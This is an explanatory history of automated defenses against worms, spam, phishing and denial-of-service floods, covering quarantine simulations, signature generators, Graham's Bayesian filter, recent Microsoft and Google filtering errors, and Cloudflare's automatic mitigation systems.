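Starting from one computer, 106 doublings in 15 minutes would have produced about 8 × 10^31 infected computers, far more than the internet had addresses. Going from one computer to 75,000 takes only 16.2 doublings, or about 2 minutes and 20 seconds. On the logistic curve, half of the vulnerable computers are infected by then, and 90% are infected less than half a minute later. In reality the last infections took longer, because the worm's own traffic filled the networks it was using. Code Red would not have doubled even once in the same 15 minutes.

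Within an hour, many sites had blocked the type of packet Slammer used. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *Inside the Slammer Worm*, point out that these filters reduced congestion but did not limit the number of infections, because the worm had already reached nearly every vulnerable computer. Although Slammer carried no destructive code, its traffic disabled terminals at the 911 emergency center in Bellevue, Washington, and part of Bank of America's network of cash machines.

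Slammer was also unusually easy to filter. It used UDP port 1434, which hardly any important internet service needed, so even a crude rule blocking that port dropped almost nothing but worm traffic. If Slammer had attacked web servers on port 80 or domain name servers, the same kind of blocking could have done more harm than the worm.

In a February column, Bradner (2003) noted that Slammer had outpaced even the Warhol worm and that people were now talking a good deal about automatic responses. Slammer met both conditions in the Pentagon's later rule for point defense, since it was time-critical and came from tens of thousands of sources at once. But stopping a worm requires many networks to act together, while a ship can protect itself with one gun.

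### How fast and how widespread a quarantine must be

In the 2003 conference paper *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues asked how quickly any containment system would have to work, whatever technology it used. They simulated 360,000 vulnerable computers, the number Code Red had infected, and at first assumed that every uninfected computer took part in the defense. Chance in the first few minutes can make one outbreak much larger than another, so they ran at least 100 simulations of each case and judged a defense by the 95th percentile of outbreak size, which only one run in twenty exceeds. They measured the damage after 24 hours, which they took as the minimum time specialists would need to prepare a cure.

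The simulated defenses used either address blocking, which drops everything sent by each computer identified as infected, or content filtering, which drops any packet containing the worm's signature. With content filtering, one warning is enough to stop all copies. "Reaction time" covers detection, passing on the warning and switching on the block.

| Probes per second | Address blocking | Content filtering | Infected after 24 hours |
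|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (like Code Red) | 20 minutes | 2 hours | about 1% |
| 100 | 3 minutes | 18 minutes | 10% |
| 1,000 | not given | 2 minutes | contained |

The 20 minutes in the first row come from the formula for *K*. At 10 probes a second and 360,000 targets among 4.3 billion addresses, an infected computer takes 20 minutes on average to find its first victim. If the defense blocks each infected computer sooner than that, it infects fewer than one other on average and the outbreak dies out. With any longer delay, the worm eventually reaches every target.

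Slammer was about as hard to stop as the fastest worm in the table. A worm's growth rate depends on its probe rate multiplied by the number of targets, and Slammer's 4,000 probes a second with 75,000 targets give nearly the same product as 1,000 probes a second with 360,000 targets. A content filter would therefore have needed to act within roughly two minutes.

Filtering would also have needed to be almost everywhere. In a second set of simulations, Moore and colleagues used a map of the routes between 11,582 networks, with only some networks filtering and a reaction time of two hours. When the customers of 75% of networks, chosen at random, filtered traffic at their own borders, a worm like Code Red still infected more than a quarter of the vulnerable computers. Filtering by the 40 largest internet service providers kept infections below 5%, because so much traffic passes through them.

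Even filters at the 100 largest providers could not contain a worm sending 100 probes a second. They covered about 99% of the routes, but the worm spread through the rest and infected at least 18% of its targets, however fast the filters reacted. Covering the remaining routes mattered more than reacting faster, but it would have required cooperation between companies that competed with one another and operated under different laws.

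These simulations assume that every warning reaches all participants at the same moment and is correct, so no harmless traffic is blocked. The paper warns that false positives in address blocking would cut off uninfected computers, but does not estimate how often this would happen. The study supports the claim that people are too slow, but does not show whether a machine could be accurate enough.

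### Automatic signatures and how to mislead them

To filter a worm by its content within minutes, defenders need a signature just as quickly, but in 2003 an expert typically wrote one by hand, hours or days after the worm appeared. *Automated Worm Fingerprinting* (Singh, Estan and colleagues, 2004) described EarlyBird, a system that generated signatures automatically. Because a worm sends much the same bytes from many computers to many others, EarlyBird watched a network link for recurring strings of bytes and counted the different senders and receivers of each. A string whose counts passed set thresholds became a signature. Over months of use at the University of California, San Diego, EarlyBird found every worm and virus known to be active on the network, and several that nobody had yet identified. The paper suggested that fully automatic defenses might be practical.

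Autograph (Kim and Karp, 2004) first picked out suspicious senders, such as those scanning many addresses, and then looked for byte strings common to what they sent, to use as signatures. Monitors at different sites shared their reports of scanning, which produced signatures sooner. But a signature based on only a few samples is more likely to match harmless traffic.

Both systems rely on a string that stays the same in every copy of a worm, but a polymorphic worm re-encodes itself each time it spreads. Some bytes usually have to stay the same, such as those that trigger the flaw. Song's lecture slides, *Primer on Internet Worms (I)*, describe finding these invariant bytes as the key to an effective signature. Polygraph, which Song and others published in 2005, combined several short invariant strings into one signature, because each alone would also occur in ordinary traffic.

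Unlike a person writing a signature, these programs did not judge whether their samples made sense, and an attacker could supply some of the traffic they learned from. In 2006 Polygraph's developers, James Newsome, Brad Karp and Dawn Song, showed that a worm could carry extra strings that looked like invariants. The program would include them in the signature, and the worm would then drop one, so that the signature no longer matched and the program had to start learning again. Roberto Perdisci and colleagues showed the same year that a worm could keep the program from finding a useful signature by sending fake attacks alongside real ones.

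An attacker could also use the defense to block legitimate traffic. Simon Chung and Aloysius Mok, at the University of Texas at Austin, called this an allergy attack. The attacker's computers behave like scanners so that the system suspects them, then send requests containing a string that ordinary visitors to a website also send. The system makes a signature from the string, and its filters block those visitors.

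The obvious protection is to reject any new signature that matches a stored collection of normal traffic. Chung and Mok later argued that this is not enough, because the collection cannot contain future traffic, such as requests for a page that will go online next week. Other researchers built generators that were harder to mislead, and found new attacks on some of them.

A signature generator can fail in this way without being attacked, as Symantec's 2007 failure in China showed. When there is an attacker, though, a false-positive rate measured in a test is a poor guide to how the system will perform, because the attacker can choose which harmless traffic it blocks. A Phalanx gun has a similar weakness in principle, but making an airliner resemble a missile is far harder than sending a web server misleading requests.

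### Welchia, the worm that removed a worm

Some people proposed fighting worms with worms, which would need no cooperation from network operators. Code Red II, an August 2001 worm unrelated to the original Code Red, left a back door on each infected computer, and a few individuals wrote programs that used the back door to disable the worm. Staniford and colleagues doubted that this would work for long, because a worm can close the hole it came in through.

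On August 11, 2003, a worm called Blaster began to spread through a flaw in a Windows networking service. A week later another worm, known as Welchia or Nachi, began entering computers on a large scale through the same flaw. It deleted Blaster, downloaded Microsoft's patch and restarted the machine. Its author, who remains unknown, had programmed it to remove itself in 2004.

Welchia did make the repair, but it searched for new targets by sending large numbers of pings, short messages that test whether an address is in use. On networks with many infected computers, the pings crowded out other traffic. According to news reports at the time, Welchia disrupted the US Navy and Marine Corps intranet and Air Canada's check-in desks, and in September it brought down the system the State Department used to check visa applicants. It also infected some banks' cash machines.

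Welchia identified its targets fairly well, since a computer it could enter did need the patch. Its heavy traffic and unscheduled restarts caused the harm. No owner had agreed to it, and no operator could slow it down or switch it off for everyone, whereas Webroot and McAfee could at least do so with their faulty updates.

Worms also became a routine nuisance. In *Santa Fe city government computers knocked out by worm*, a discussion among network operators, one contributor wrote that internet providers generally saw worms as a capacity planning problem because they could not repair their customers' computers. New worms sometimes displaced old ones, as Nachi did with Blaster, but most never disappeared entirely.

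### What vendors and operators adopted

In August 2004 Microsoft released Service Pack 2 for Windows XP, which turned on a firewall by default, urged users to switch on automatic updates and limited how many unanswered connection attempts a computer could have open at once. By then, many internet providers had blocked some of the ports that worms used, and home routers that shared one address among several computers kept out most unrequested connections as a side effect.

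All of these measures reduce *K* before an outbreak starts. Firewalls and updates reduce *N*, the number of computers a worm can reach and infect, and connection limits reduce *r*, the rate at which each infected computer can probe others. None of them depends on detecting a worm. A firewall on a home computer blocks all unrequested incoming connections, which draws few complaints because home users rarely need them.

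In 2002, Matthew Williamson of Hewlett-Packard proposed limiting connections to new addresses. Moore and colleagues judged that if every computer had such a limit, worms would spread up to ten times more slowly, though still exponentially. Code Red would have taken about five days to spread instead of half a day, long enough for people to act. A false positive only delays a connection rather than blocking it. Even so, Microsoft's version annoyed users of file-sharing programs, which open many connections. Some shared a patch that removed the limit, and Microsoft eventually dropped it.

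Automatic quarantine did come into use inside private networks. Schneier's *Internet Quarantines* describes products that check whether a computer has current patches and antivirus software before letting it connect, and may confine a computer that fails the check to a restricted part of the network. Schneier was commenting on a 2010 proposal by Scott Charney of Microsoft that internet providers quarantine customers' infected computers and clean them before letting them reconnect.

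Nobody built the internet-wide system that the simulations called for, in which detectors would recognize a new worm and filters everywhere would block it within minutes. Staniford and colleagues had foreseen several of the obstacles in 2002, asking who would control the filters, who would have to host them and who would be liable for harm to legitimate traffic. A company that quarantines its own computers can settle all of these questions itself.

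The need also became less pressing because fewer computers accepted unsolicited connections and because criminals came to prefer quieter methods that earned money. Fast worms occasionally returned. In May 2017 WannaCry infected some 200,000 Windows computers through a flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. A researcher halted most of its spread the day the outbreak began by registering a domain name that the worm looked up before infecting other machines.

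## Email filtering from 2002

Many of the criminals who gave up on fast worms used infected computers to send unwanted email. A message does no harm until somebody reads it and acts on it, so a mail filter can take seconds or even minutes to decide. People automated the decision because of the volume of mail. Phishing emails try to trick people into giving away passwords or money, and Microsoft's filters caught 8.3 billion of them in the first quarter of 2026, or more than 1,000 a second, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Flagged 8.3B Phishing Emails in Q1 as QR Codes, CAPTCHAs Rise*.

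### The path of a message

When the sender's mail server connects, the recipient's server first looks up its network address and can refuse a message before receiving any of the text. Large providers score addresses by the mail that came from them in the past, and many also use shared blocklists of addresses known for spam. The lookup uses almost no computing resources, but the decision is based on the sending computer, and often its neighbors on the network, rather than the message.

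The server then checks whether the message comes from the domain it claims, such as a bank's. Playtech's *Microsoft blochează e-mailuri legitime în Outlook.com* (2026) describes the three usual mechanisms. With SPF, a domain's owner publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. DKIM adds a cryptographic signature, which also shows that nobody altered the message in transit. With DMARC, the owner tells receiving servers what to do with mail that fails these checks. Authentication stops impersonation but does not show that a sender is honest, because a spammer can register a new domain and pass all three.

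After the earlier checks, a classifier examines the message's words, links and attachments and combines its findings with the results of those checks into a score. Depending on the score, the provider delivers the message, puts it in the spam folder, quarantines it or rejects it.

The provider can also reclassify a message after delivery. Microsoft's zero-hour auto purge rechecks mail delivered in the previous 48 hours and moves messages now classified as malicious to the junk folder or quarantine. This helps against attackers who send a link to a harmless page and replace the page once the mail is in the inbox. A mistake at this stage can remove a message the recipient has already seen and meant to answer.

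### What a wrong decision costs

The same misjudgment can cost a few seconds or a lost contract, depending on what the filter does with the message.

| Action | What the sender learns | What the recipient can do |
|---|---|---|
| Spam folder | Nothing | Find the message, usually for up to 30 days |
| Quarantine | Usually nothing | Release the message or ask an administrator to |
| Rejection | The sender's server reports an error | Nothing until the sender tries again |
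| Silent deletion | Nothing | Nothing |

When a filter wrongly sends a message to the spam folder, the mistake is easy to correct because the message still reaches the only person who can recognize it as wanted. Rejecting a message warns the sender, but automated systems send many invoices and login codes, and often nobody reads the error reports they receive. If a provider accepts a message and then silently deletes it, neither the sender nor the recipient has any reason to look for it.

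Microsoft's quarantine lies between these cases. By default, users can release ordinary spam themselves, but only an administrator can release messages classified as high-confidence phishing. This keeps users from releasing phishing messages by mistake, but legitimate messages misclassified this way take longer to recover.

### Graham's filter

Early filters mostly used rules that people wrote by hand. In the essay *A Plan for Spam* (2002), the programmer Paul Graham recounts spending about six months writing such rules. One that looked only for the word "click" would have caught 79.7% of his spam, but also 1.2% of his legitimate mail. The last few percent of spam was very hard to recognize, and each time he made the rules stricter he got more false positives.

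He then wrote a program that learned from two collections of his own mail, each with about 4,000 messages, one of spam and one of legitimate mail. For each word it calculated the probability that a message containing it was spam:

*p* = (*s* / *S*) / (*s* / *S* + 2*g* / *G*)

Here *s* and *g* are how many times the word occurs in the spam and the legitimate mail, and *S* and *G* are the numbers of messages in the two collections. The program ignored very rare words, kept every *p* between 0.01 and 0.99, and assigned new words a probability of 0.4. Graham included the 2 to reduce false positives by counting every occurrence in legitimate mail twice. A word that occurs 40 times in each collection has a probability of 0.33 with the 2 and would have 0.5 without it.

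When a message arrived, the program picked the 15 words whose probabilities were furthest from 0.5 and combined them:

*P* = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₁₅) / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₁₅ + (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*₁₅))

It treated the message as spam if *P* was above 0.9. Suppose a message has just three notable words, with probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.20. Then

0.99 × 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.1881

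0.01 × 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.0004

*P* = 0.1881 / (0.1881 + 0.0004) ≈ 0.998

The message goes to the spam folder, although one of its words is four times as likely to indicate legitimate mail as spam. A fourth word with a spam probability of 0.01 would lower *P* to 0.83 and let the message through. "Lisp", the name of a programming language, was such a word for Graham. It appeared in much of his legitimate mail and none of his spam, and he called it a kind of password for writing to him.

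Graham acknowledges in *Better Bayesian Filtering* (2003) that the formula makes two simplifications. It treats words as independent, though "money" and "back" often occur together in spam, so its estimates tend to be too close to 0 or 1. Graham also left out the base rate, in effect assuming that half of all mail is spam, because the proportion in his inbox changed from hour to hour. This matters little in the example, where *P* would fall only from 0.998 to 0.98 if one message in ten were spam.

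### Why he weighted against false positives

Graham thought that for most users, losing a legitimate message was about ten times as bad as receiving a spam. He also saw that better filters make the remaining false positives more dangerous, because people stop checking what the filter has caught. In the month to January 10, 2003, he received about 1,750 spams. His filter let four of them through and wrongly caught three legitimate messages, so he would have had to look through nearly 600 spams for each message he rescued.

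Two of the three false positives were newsletters from companies he had bought from, which had switched to commercial bulk senders. He minded only the third, a message from Egypt in capital letters that the filter misclassified as a Nigerian scam.

In 2002 Graham reported that his filter missed fewer than 5 spams per 1,000 and produced no false positives in about 4,000 legitimate messages. By the rule of three, the true false positive rate could have been as high as 0.075%. By January 2003 he had counted five false positives in about 7,740 legitimate messages, or 0.06%. He did not trust this rate either, because the sample was small and he regarded each false positive as a bug he could fix. The filter had also learned from its user's own mail, and the *Plan for Spam FAQ* reported similar results for only one other user.

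Graham compared his results with those of Patrick Pantel and Dekang Lin, who had tested a similar filter in 1998. They trained it on only 160 spams and 466 legitimate messages, ignored the headers, which record each message's route and sender, and did not weight it against false positives. Such results can be compared on one scale using the score from Virus Bulletin, which has tested commercial spam filters since 2009. The score is the spam catch rate minus five times the false-positive rate, and a product needs at least 98 to pass.

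| Filter | Spam caught | Legitimate mail caught | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "click" | 79.7% | 1.2% | 73.7 |
| Pantel and Lin, 1998 | 92% | 1.16% | 86.2 |
| Graham, 2002–2003 | 99.75% | 0.06% | 99.4 |

The comparison is rough, since the filters handled different mail and Virus Bulletin counts wrongly blocked newsletters less heavily than personal mail. But it reflects Graham's view that a filter with more than 1% false positives was unacceptable to many people, whatever its catch rate.

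### Error rates at a large provider

Google's figures for Gmail are similar to Graham's. In July 2015 the company said that spam made up less than 0.1% of the mail in an average inbox, and that less than 0.05% of wanted mail went to the spam folder. At that rate, someone who receives 20 wanted messages a day would have up to four a year sent to the spam folder. Google has since preferred to cite Gmail's detection rate, saying that it blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. That rate doesn't measure how much wanted mail Gmail misfiles.

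A provider learns of a false positive mainly when a user moves the message back to the inbox. People who never open the spam folder report nothing, so the provider's own count of false positives is probably too low. Google has also encouraged people not to check the folder. In *This morning's spam filter issue*, an apology for a fault, Gmail engineer Taylor (2009) assured users that they should ordinarily never have to.

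Graham wanted each user to have a separate filter, so that spammers could not tune a message until it passed a copy of one common filter, and a mistake in one person's filter would affect only that person. Large providers did adopt learning from users' mail and reports, but they apply much the same models and rules to everyone. This lets them recognize a new campaign from its first few victims, but it also allows one bad rule to misfile many customers' mail at once.

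### Senders on the wrong list

A content filter's false positives tend to look like spam, and Graham thought people would mind losing these messages least. He pointed out that blocklists stop mail from people who merely chose the wrong internet provider.

Early in 2026 a number of senders had this experience with Outlook.com, Microsoft's free mail service. CNews' *Microsoft отравляет жизнь всему миру* (2026), which relays reports in The Register, describes a company whose mail to Outlook.com began to bounce in late January. According to the error message, the cause was the company's network, part of which was on Microsoft's blocklist. But Microsoft's tool for checking an address's reputation showed no problem. The company also belonged to a program through which Microsoft passes on spam complaints, and had received none.

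More senders complained in February. Rambler's *Пользователи Outlook столкнулись с проблемами доставки сообщений* lists an administrator who sent automatic notices for libraries, as well as firms that provided email to medical institutions, and describes Outlook.com blocking invoices, delivery notices and login codes. The bounce messages did not always make clear where the fault was, so many people blamed their own provider. These accounts come from senders who were angry enough to complain, and some may have shared a network with spammers. But they show that a small sender can do little about a block when the receiving company's own records contain no reason for it.

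### Faulty rules at Microsoft and Google, 2025 and 2026

Exchange Online, Microsoft's paid email service for organizations, repeatedly misclassified whole classes of mail. Ubirata Online's *Exchange Online flags legitimate emails as phishing* mentions a fault in March 2025 that quarantined some users' messages. It also mentions one in May, when a machine-learning model marked mail from Gmail accounts as spam. In September a detection rule treated web addresses nested inside other web addresses as malicious. According to Cyber Security News, users could not open such links in email or in Teams, Microsoft's chat program, and administrators received false alerts about dangerous clicks.

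The longest of these incidents for which Microsoft gave exact times lasted from 00:26 UTC on February 5, 2026 to 14:00 on February 12. Microsoft's closing notice to customers, *EX1227432* (2026), attributes it to an updated rule that was meant to catch more sophisticated phishing links but quarantined legitimate mail. According to *Microsoft anti phishing rules mistakenly blocked emails teams messages*, the company's preliminary report attributed it to a logic error that had flagged thousands of legitimate addresses. Microsoft said only that "some users" were affected. It started releasing the messages within days, but the last ones did not arrive until the end of the incident, too late for time-sensitive messages to be of much use.

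In November 2026 a faulty spam rule at Outlook.com rejected legitimate mail instead of quarantining it. Senders began to report bounces around November 5 or 6, and Microsoft withdrew the rule and restored service on November 9, according to Mynavi News' *Microsoft、Outlook.com宛てメールが届かない不具合を修正 迷惑メール判定の誤りが原因* (2026). The fault lasted about half as long as the February incident, but Microsoft had no stored copies to release, so senders had to notice the bounces and resend their messages. Windows Central's *That missing Outlook email may never have arrived* advised people waiting for something important to ask the sender, since the rejected mail would not be in their spam folder.

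Independent tests during the incident found that Outlook.com was rejecting mail from domains without DMARC records. Since 2025 Microsoft had required these records from domains that sent its users more than 5,000 messages a day. On November 7 Al Iverson, who writes the site Spamresource, removed the DMARC records from several of his domains, and Outlook.com then rejected his mail. ENTER.CO's *Outlook.com ya rechaza correos de dominios que no tienen DMARC* reports that the firm DMARKOFF got the same result at all 16 of its test mailboxes, and that even the most permissive DMARC record was enough to get the mail accepted. Iverson could not tell whether Microsoft had changed its policy on purpose. Missing records cannot explain every rejection, because Clubic's *Outlook.com : si vous ne recevez plus d'email c'est normal* describes rejected messages that had passed all three authentication checks,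 and some that got through unchanged minutes later.

On January 24, 2026, a brief fault in one component made other systems retry their requests so often that they overloaded Gmail's spam checks for 4 hours and 53 minutes, according to Google's *Incident affecting Gmail* (2026). Gmail still delivered the unchecked mail, usually within 10 minutes, with a banner warning that Gmail had not scanned it for spam or harmful software, so users had to judge those messages themselves. Google reported no lost messages. Holding all mail until the checks recovered would have been safer against phishing, but it would have delayed legitimate mail for up to five hours.

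### One slash in Google's list, January 31, 2009

Google had made a similar mistake in web blocking years earlier. Its search engine checked results against a list of sites known to install malicious software, a service now called Safe Browsing, and labeled any matches "This site may harm your computer". On the morning of January 31, 2009, somebody entered "/" in an update to the list. Every web address contains a slash, so the entry matched all of them. *Human Error Caused Google Glitch* (Eddy, 2009) quotes Google's explanation that the warnings began between 6:27 and 6:40 a.m. Pacific time and disappeared between 7:10 and 7:25, so each user saw them for about 40 minutes.

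Google already released such updates in stages, but only minutes apart, and the bad entry had reached everyone before engineers withdrew it. Google promised stricter checks on the file. Even testing each new entry against a few well-known harmless sites would have caught this one.

The mistake also knocked the website of StopBadware, a nonprofit that helped Google set its criteria, offline. Dark Reading's *google typo causes malware warning misfire* reports that users who clicked on a result reached a warning page with a link to the site, and too many of them followed it. Gmail used the same malware list and sent some legitimate mail to spam folders between 6 and 8 a.m. HotHardware's *Google's Malware Fiasco Spreads to Gmail* suggests that Gmail probably did not misfile everything because the list was only one of hundreds of signals in its filter. By the next day an automatic fix had returned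 the messages to most people's inboxes.

### Phishing written by language models

Language models can write fluent messages in any language and vary each copy, so filters can no longer rely on clumsy wording or identical text sent to many people. In 2002 Graham predicted something similar, that filters would force spammers toward short, neutral messages with a link. One of the four spams his filter missed in a 2003 test was of this kind. He thought senders would find it harder to disguise the servers they used than the text.

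Much of the most effective fraud was already hard to recognize from its wording. Microsoft counted 10.7 million attacks in the first quarter of 2026 by criminals posing as a colleague or business partner. Each month, 82–84% of the first messages were generic openers such as "Are you at your desk?", which can be written without a language model. These figures include only attacks Microsoft detected, so they don't measure how much more of this mail now gets past its filters.

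In an experiment that Fredrik Heiding and colleagues published in 2024, 54% of recipients clicked a link in messages that a language model had researched and written. Messages by human experts did equally well, while 12% of recipients clicked a link in ordinary phishing mail. The study had 101 participants in four groups, so the percentages are imprecise. It measured how people respond to messages that have already arrived. The results mean that a phishing message a filter misses is more likely to get a click, but they do not show that filters miss more.

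In September 2025, Microsoft described an email campaign in which attackers had hidden malicious code in an image file by disguising it with business vocabulary. Microsoft judged that a language model had probably written the code. Its filter blocked the messages anyway, partly because of the servers involved and because each message had the same address as sender and recipient, with the real targets in the blind-copy field. This is a single case in which the filter worked, and Microsoft chose to publish it.

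Attacking the servers has a limited effect too. In early March 2026, Microsoft, Europol and other partners disrupted Tycoon2FA, a service that rents out phishing pages that can get around two-step logins. Microsoft reported that phishing attacks using the service rose 44% in February and fell 15% in March, which left them about a fifth above January's level.

Filters have the least evidence of fraud when criminals write from a hijacked account. The message passes SPF, DKIM and DMARC, the address has a good reputation, and a language model given the owner's earlier mail can imitate the owner's style. The remaining evidence is mostly the request itself, such as a change of bank details, which honest suppliers sometimes send too.

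## Automatic mitigation of denial-of-service floods, 2000–2026

A single packet in a DDoS attack can look legitimate, as can an email from a hijacked mailbox asking for new bank details. The harm comes from the number of packets, and so does most of the evidence, since thousands of machines rarely send nearly identical packets to one address at the same moment outside an attack. Defenders also have less time to stop a flood than a fraudulent email, because a website goes offline as soon as its connection fills up. Over about twenty years, the companies that defend against floods went from telephoning one another to filtering traffic within seconds, without anyone approving each response.

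### How a flood works

*The Age of DDoScovery* (Hiesgen, Nawrocki et al., 2024) describes two main classes of flood. In a direct-path attack, the attacker's machines send packets straight to the target. The classic example is the SYN flood. A SYN packet opens a TCP connection, the kind that carries web pages and email, and the server sets aside some memory while it waits for the client to continue. The attacker sends millions of SYN packets and never continues. Many attackers also spoof the source addresses, writing false ones into the packets, so a list of addresses to block is useless.

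In a reflection-amplification attack, the attacker sends small requests to other people's servers and gives the target's address as the sender. The servers send their much larger answers to the target. If a 60-byte request produces a 3,000-byte answer, an attacker who can send 1 gigabit per second (Gbps) can cause a 50 Gbps flood. Servers that look up domain names (DNS) or tell the time (NTP) are common reflectors.

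Other attackers use HTTP floods, which consist of complete web requests. Each attacking machine has to use its real address and do more work, but the requests are harder to tell from ordinary visits.

Attackers often use a botnet of infected computers or household devices, or pay a "booter" service to run the attack. An hour-long attack cost as little as $10 in 2020, according to a price index cited in Yoachimik's *A deep-dive into Cloudflare’s autonomous edge DDoS protection*.

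### Telephone calls, blackholes and scrubbing centers

In February 2000 a Canadian teenager flooded Yahoo with traffic from computers he had broken into, making its site unreachable for about three hours. Attacks on eBay, CNN and Amazon followed within days. Defense at that time was mostly manual. Engineers at the target looked for a pattern in the traffic and wrote a filter for it on their router. They also phoned their internet provider to ask for the same filter, because filtering at the target's end does not relieve a full connection. If the attacker had spoofed the source addresses, the provider had to find out which neighboring network the flood came from and call its engineers, who then did the same. If the attack stopped before they reached the source, they could not trace it further.

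Blackholing replaced many of these calls with a message between routers. Networks use a protocol called BGP to tell each other which addresses they can reach. A network under attack can announce the attacked address over BGP with a marker that asks its neighbors to discard everything sent there. This makes that one address unreachable, as the attacker intended. According to *Inferring BGP Blackholing Activity in the Internet*, hundreds of networks and about 50 internet exchange points (sites where many networks connect to exchange traffic) offered the service, and its use grew sixfold between 2014 and 2017.

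In *Down the Black Hole* (2019), Nawrocki, Blendin and colleagues tracked blackholing at a large European exchange point for 104 days from September 2018. They counted about 34,000 events, only a third of which came within an hour after a visible jump in traffic. They could not match 60% of the events to any known use. Operators had probably set some of the blackholes by hand and forgotten them, leaving the owners of the addresses with connection problems that are hard to trace.

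Blackholing also removed less traffic than operators expected. On average, only half of the packets sent to a blackholed address were dropped. Each network decides whether to honor a blackholing request, and most routers reject routes to a single address by default. Among the 100 networks that sent the most traffic to blackholed addresses, 32 dropped nearly all of it and 55 dropped almost none.

To estimate the harm to legitimate traffic, they picked about 1,000 servers whose normal traffic always used the same few ports (numbers that distinguish the services on one computer) and counted the packets sent to those ports while a blackhole was active. They found such traffic in 300 events, with up to a million packets per event in a sample of one in 10,000. These counts are an upper limit for the servers studied, because attackers can aim at the same ports. The counts exclude home users and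 servers with too little traffic to analyze.

In 90% of the events with a visible attack, it would have been enough to drop only the traffic of well-known reflection protocols and let the rest through. Operators could also have sent the blackhole request only to neighbors that carried attack traffic, but hardly any did. Nawrocki and colleagues concluded that operators were mainly protecting their own networks and cared little about keeping the victim reachable.

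Most of the jumps in traffic came less than ten minutes before the blackhole, so software probably triggered many of the blackholes. *DDoS Never Dies* (2021), a study of reflection attacks at an exchange point, also infers automation from short delays. Blackholing was therefore one of the first automatic defenses against floods, but only 3.82% of the attacks in that study led to a blackhole.

Scrubbing centers keep the victim online. The victim's network changes its routes so that all its traffic goes first to a company with very large connections, which drops the attack packets and sends on the rest. Prolexic, which Barrett Lyon founded in 2003, sold this service to online casinos that criminals were extorting. A customer who reroutes traffic only during attacks stays exposed until someone notices the attack and the new route takes effect. Permanent rerouting closes that gap but costs more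 and can slow connections. *IXmon* (2020) found rerouting during three of the reflection attacks it detected and blackholing during none.

### Hand-written filters at Cloudflare, 2012–2015

Cloudflare, an American company whose servers stand between websites and their visitors, filters attack traffic in the same data centers that handle its customers' traffic. It gives many data centers the same network address, a technique called Anycast, which spreads a flood from many countries among them. In March 2013, according to Cloudflare's *The DDoS that almost broke the Internet*, the company used Anycast to absorb a 120 Gbps flood against Spamhaus, an anti-spam organization. The flood was among the largest Cloudflare had seen.

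Cloudflare's staff still applied many filters by hand. Matthew Prince, the company's chief executive, explained in *Post Mortem* that in September 2012, after fighting a large flood through the night, staff misapplied a rate limit and contributed to an outage.

A worse failure followed on March 3, 2013. During an attack on a customer's DNS servers, a tool that profiled attacks reported packets of 99,971 to 99,985 bytes. Cloudflare's network accepted no packet larger than 4,470 bytes, so the tool's figures had to be wrong. An engineer missed the error, turned the figures into a filter and sent it to the routers. No packet could match the filter, but the routers used up all their memory trying to process it and crashed. Every site behind Cloudflare went offline for about an hour. The company had 23 data centers in 14 countries, and Prince recounts in *Today's Outage Post Mortem* that staff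 telephoned the ones with unresponsive routers and asked people there to restart them.

In *Meet Gatebot*, Majkowski describes engineers who made mistakes under stress, lost track of details as filters grew more complex, and often applied filters so broad that they also affected legitimate traffic. In early 2015 Cloudflare created Gatebot, which detects unusual traffic in a small sample of packets, chooses a response and sends it to servers around the world. Some versions could still ask an operator for confirmation. The versions that controlled the servers' firewalls acted between 30 and 1,500 times a day. Majkowski considered Gatebot much more precise than the most experienced engineers, but he gave no error rates for either.

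### How dosd filters a flood

Gatebot analyzes its samples in Cloudflare's core data centers. This suits large floods that arrive in many places at once, but it can miss small local attacks. In mid-2019 Cloudflare started using dosd (denial-of-service daemon), a background program that runs on every server in every data center and can filter an attack without waiting for a decision from the core data centers.

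Every packet that reaches a server first passes through L4Drop, a set of small programs that discard whatever matches an existing filter. L4Drop also copies a sample of the packets for dosd. Because dosd examines the copies while the originals continue, the analysis doesn't delay visitors, but the first packets of a new attack get through. According to Yoachimik, dosd samples packets at 81 times Gatebot's rate, which lets it detect smaller attacks.

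dosd then checks the samples against a set of rules. According to Cloudflare's *How DDoS protection works*, the rules cover known attack tools, packets that violate a protocol, excessive traffic, and requests that make the customer's own server return many errors. The errors are useful evidence because they indicate harm as well as volume.

When traffic matches a rule, dosd builds a signature from whatever the attack packets have in common. If 50,000 machines send SYN packets with the same length and sequence number, the signature includes those two values but not the source addresses, which differ from packet to packet. EarlyBird, the 2004 worm detector, worked on the same principle, and dosd could in theory be vulnerable to the same allergy attacks, which trick a filter into blocking real visitors.

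Next, dosd places the filter where dropping a packet takes the least computing power. For network-layer floods, which consist of raw packets, it uses L4Drop. This runs in XDP, a part of Linux that handles a packet almost as soon as it arrives, before the rest of the operating system processes it. A filter against an HTTP flood starts out in the web proxy, the program that reads complete requests. If the flood is very large, Cloudflare moves the filter down to iptables, the Linux firewall, which can drop the sender's packets before they reach the proxy. Dropping packets early helps each server keep enough capacity for legitimate visitors. Majkowski reported that an earlier Cloudflare program of this kind could process more than 5 million attack packets a second on one processor core.

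Some floods are spread too thinly for any one server to detect. Cloudflare's *Main components* describes a central version of dosd that receives samples from every data center and sends filters back to all of them. In the months before Yoachimik wrote, the copies of dosd on individual servers detected 98.6% of network-layer attacks, so most attacks did not need the central version.

Finally, the filter expires soon after traffic stops matching it, so Cloudflare's staff do not have to remember to remove it. Operators evidently forgot to remove some blackholes. The expiry gives less protection against mistakes, because a filter that wrongly matches a steady stream of legitimate traffic would presumably stay in place until someone intervened.

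Each rule has a sensitivity level, which determines how much matching traffic triggers it, and a default action that depends on how strongly a match indicates an attack. The default may be to block if the evidence is strong, but if it is weaker, dosd can limit the rate of requests or send a challenge, a test that a browser or its user must pass before the page loads. A mistaken challenge delays a person by a few seconds, though it can shut out a harmless program that cannot answer it. Customers can lower a rule's sensitivity after a false positive. They can also set the rule only to log matches, as administrators can with the Microsoft Defender rule that deleted shortcuts in 2023. Cloudflare does not give customers the exact thresholds, which vary by rule, data center and traffic pattern.

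Cloudflare says that the whole sequence, from detection to a working filter, takes up to three seconds on average.

### Attacks too short and too many for people

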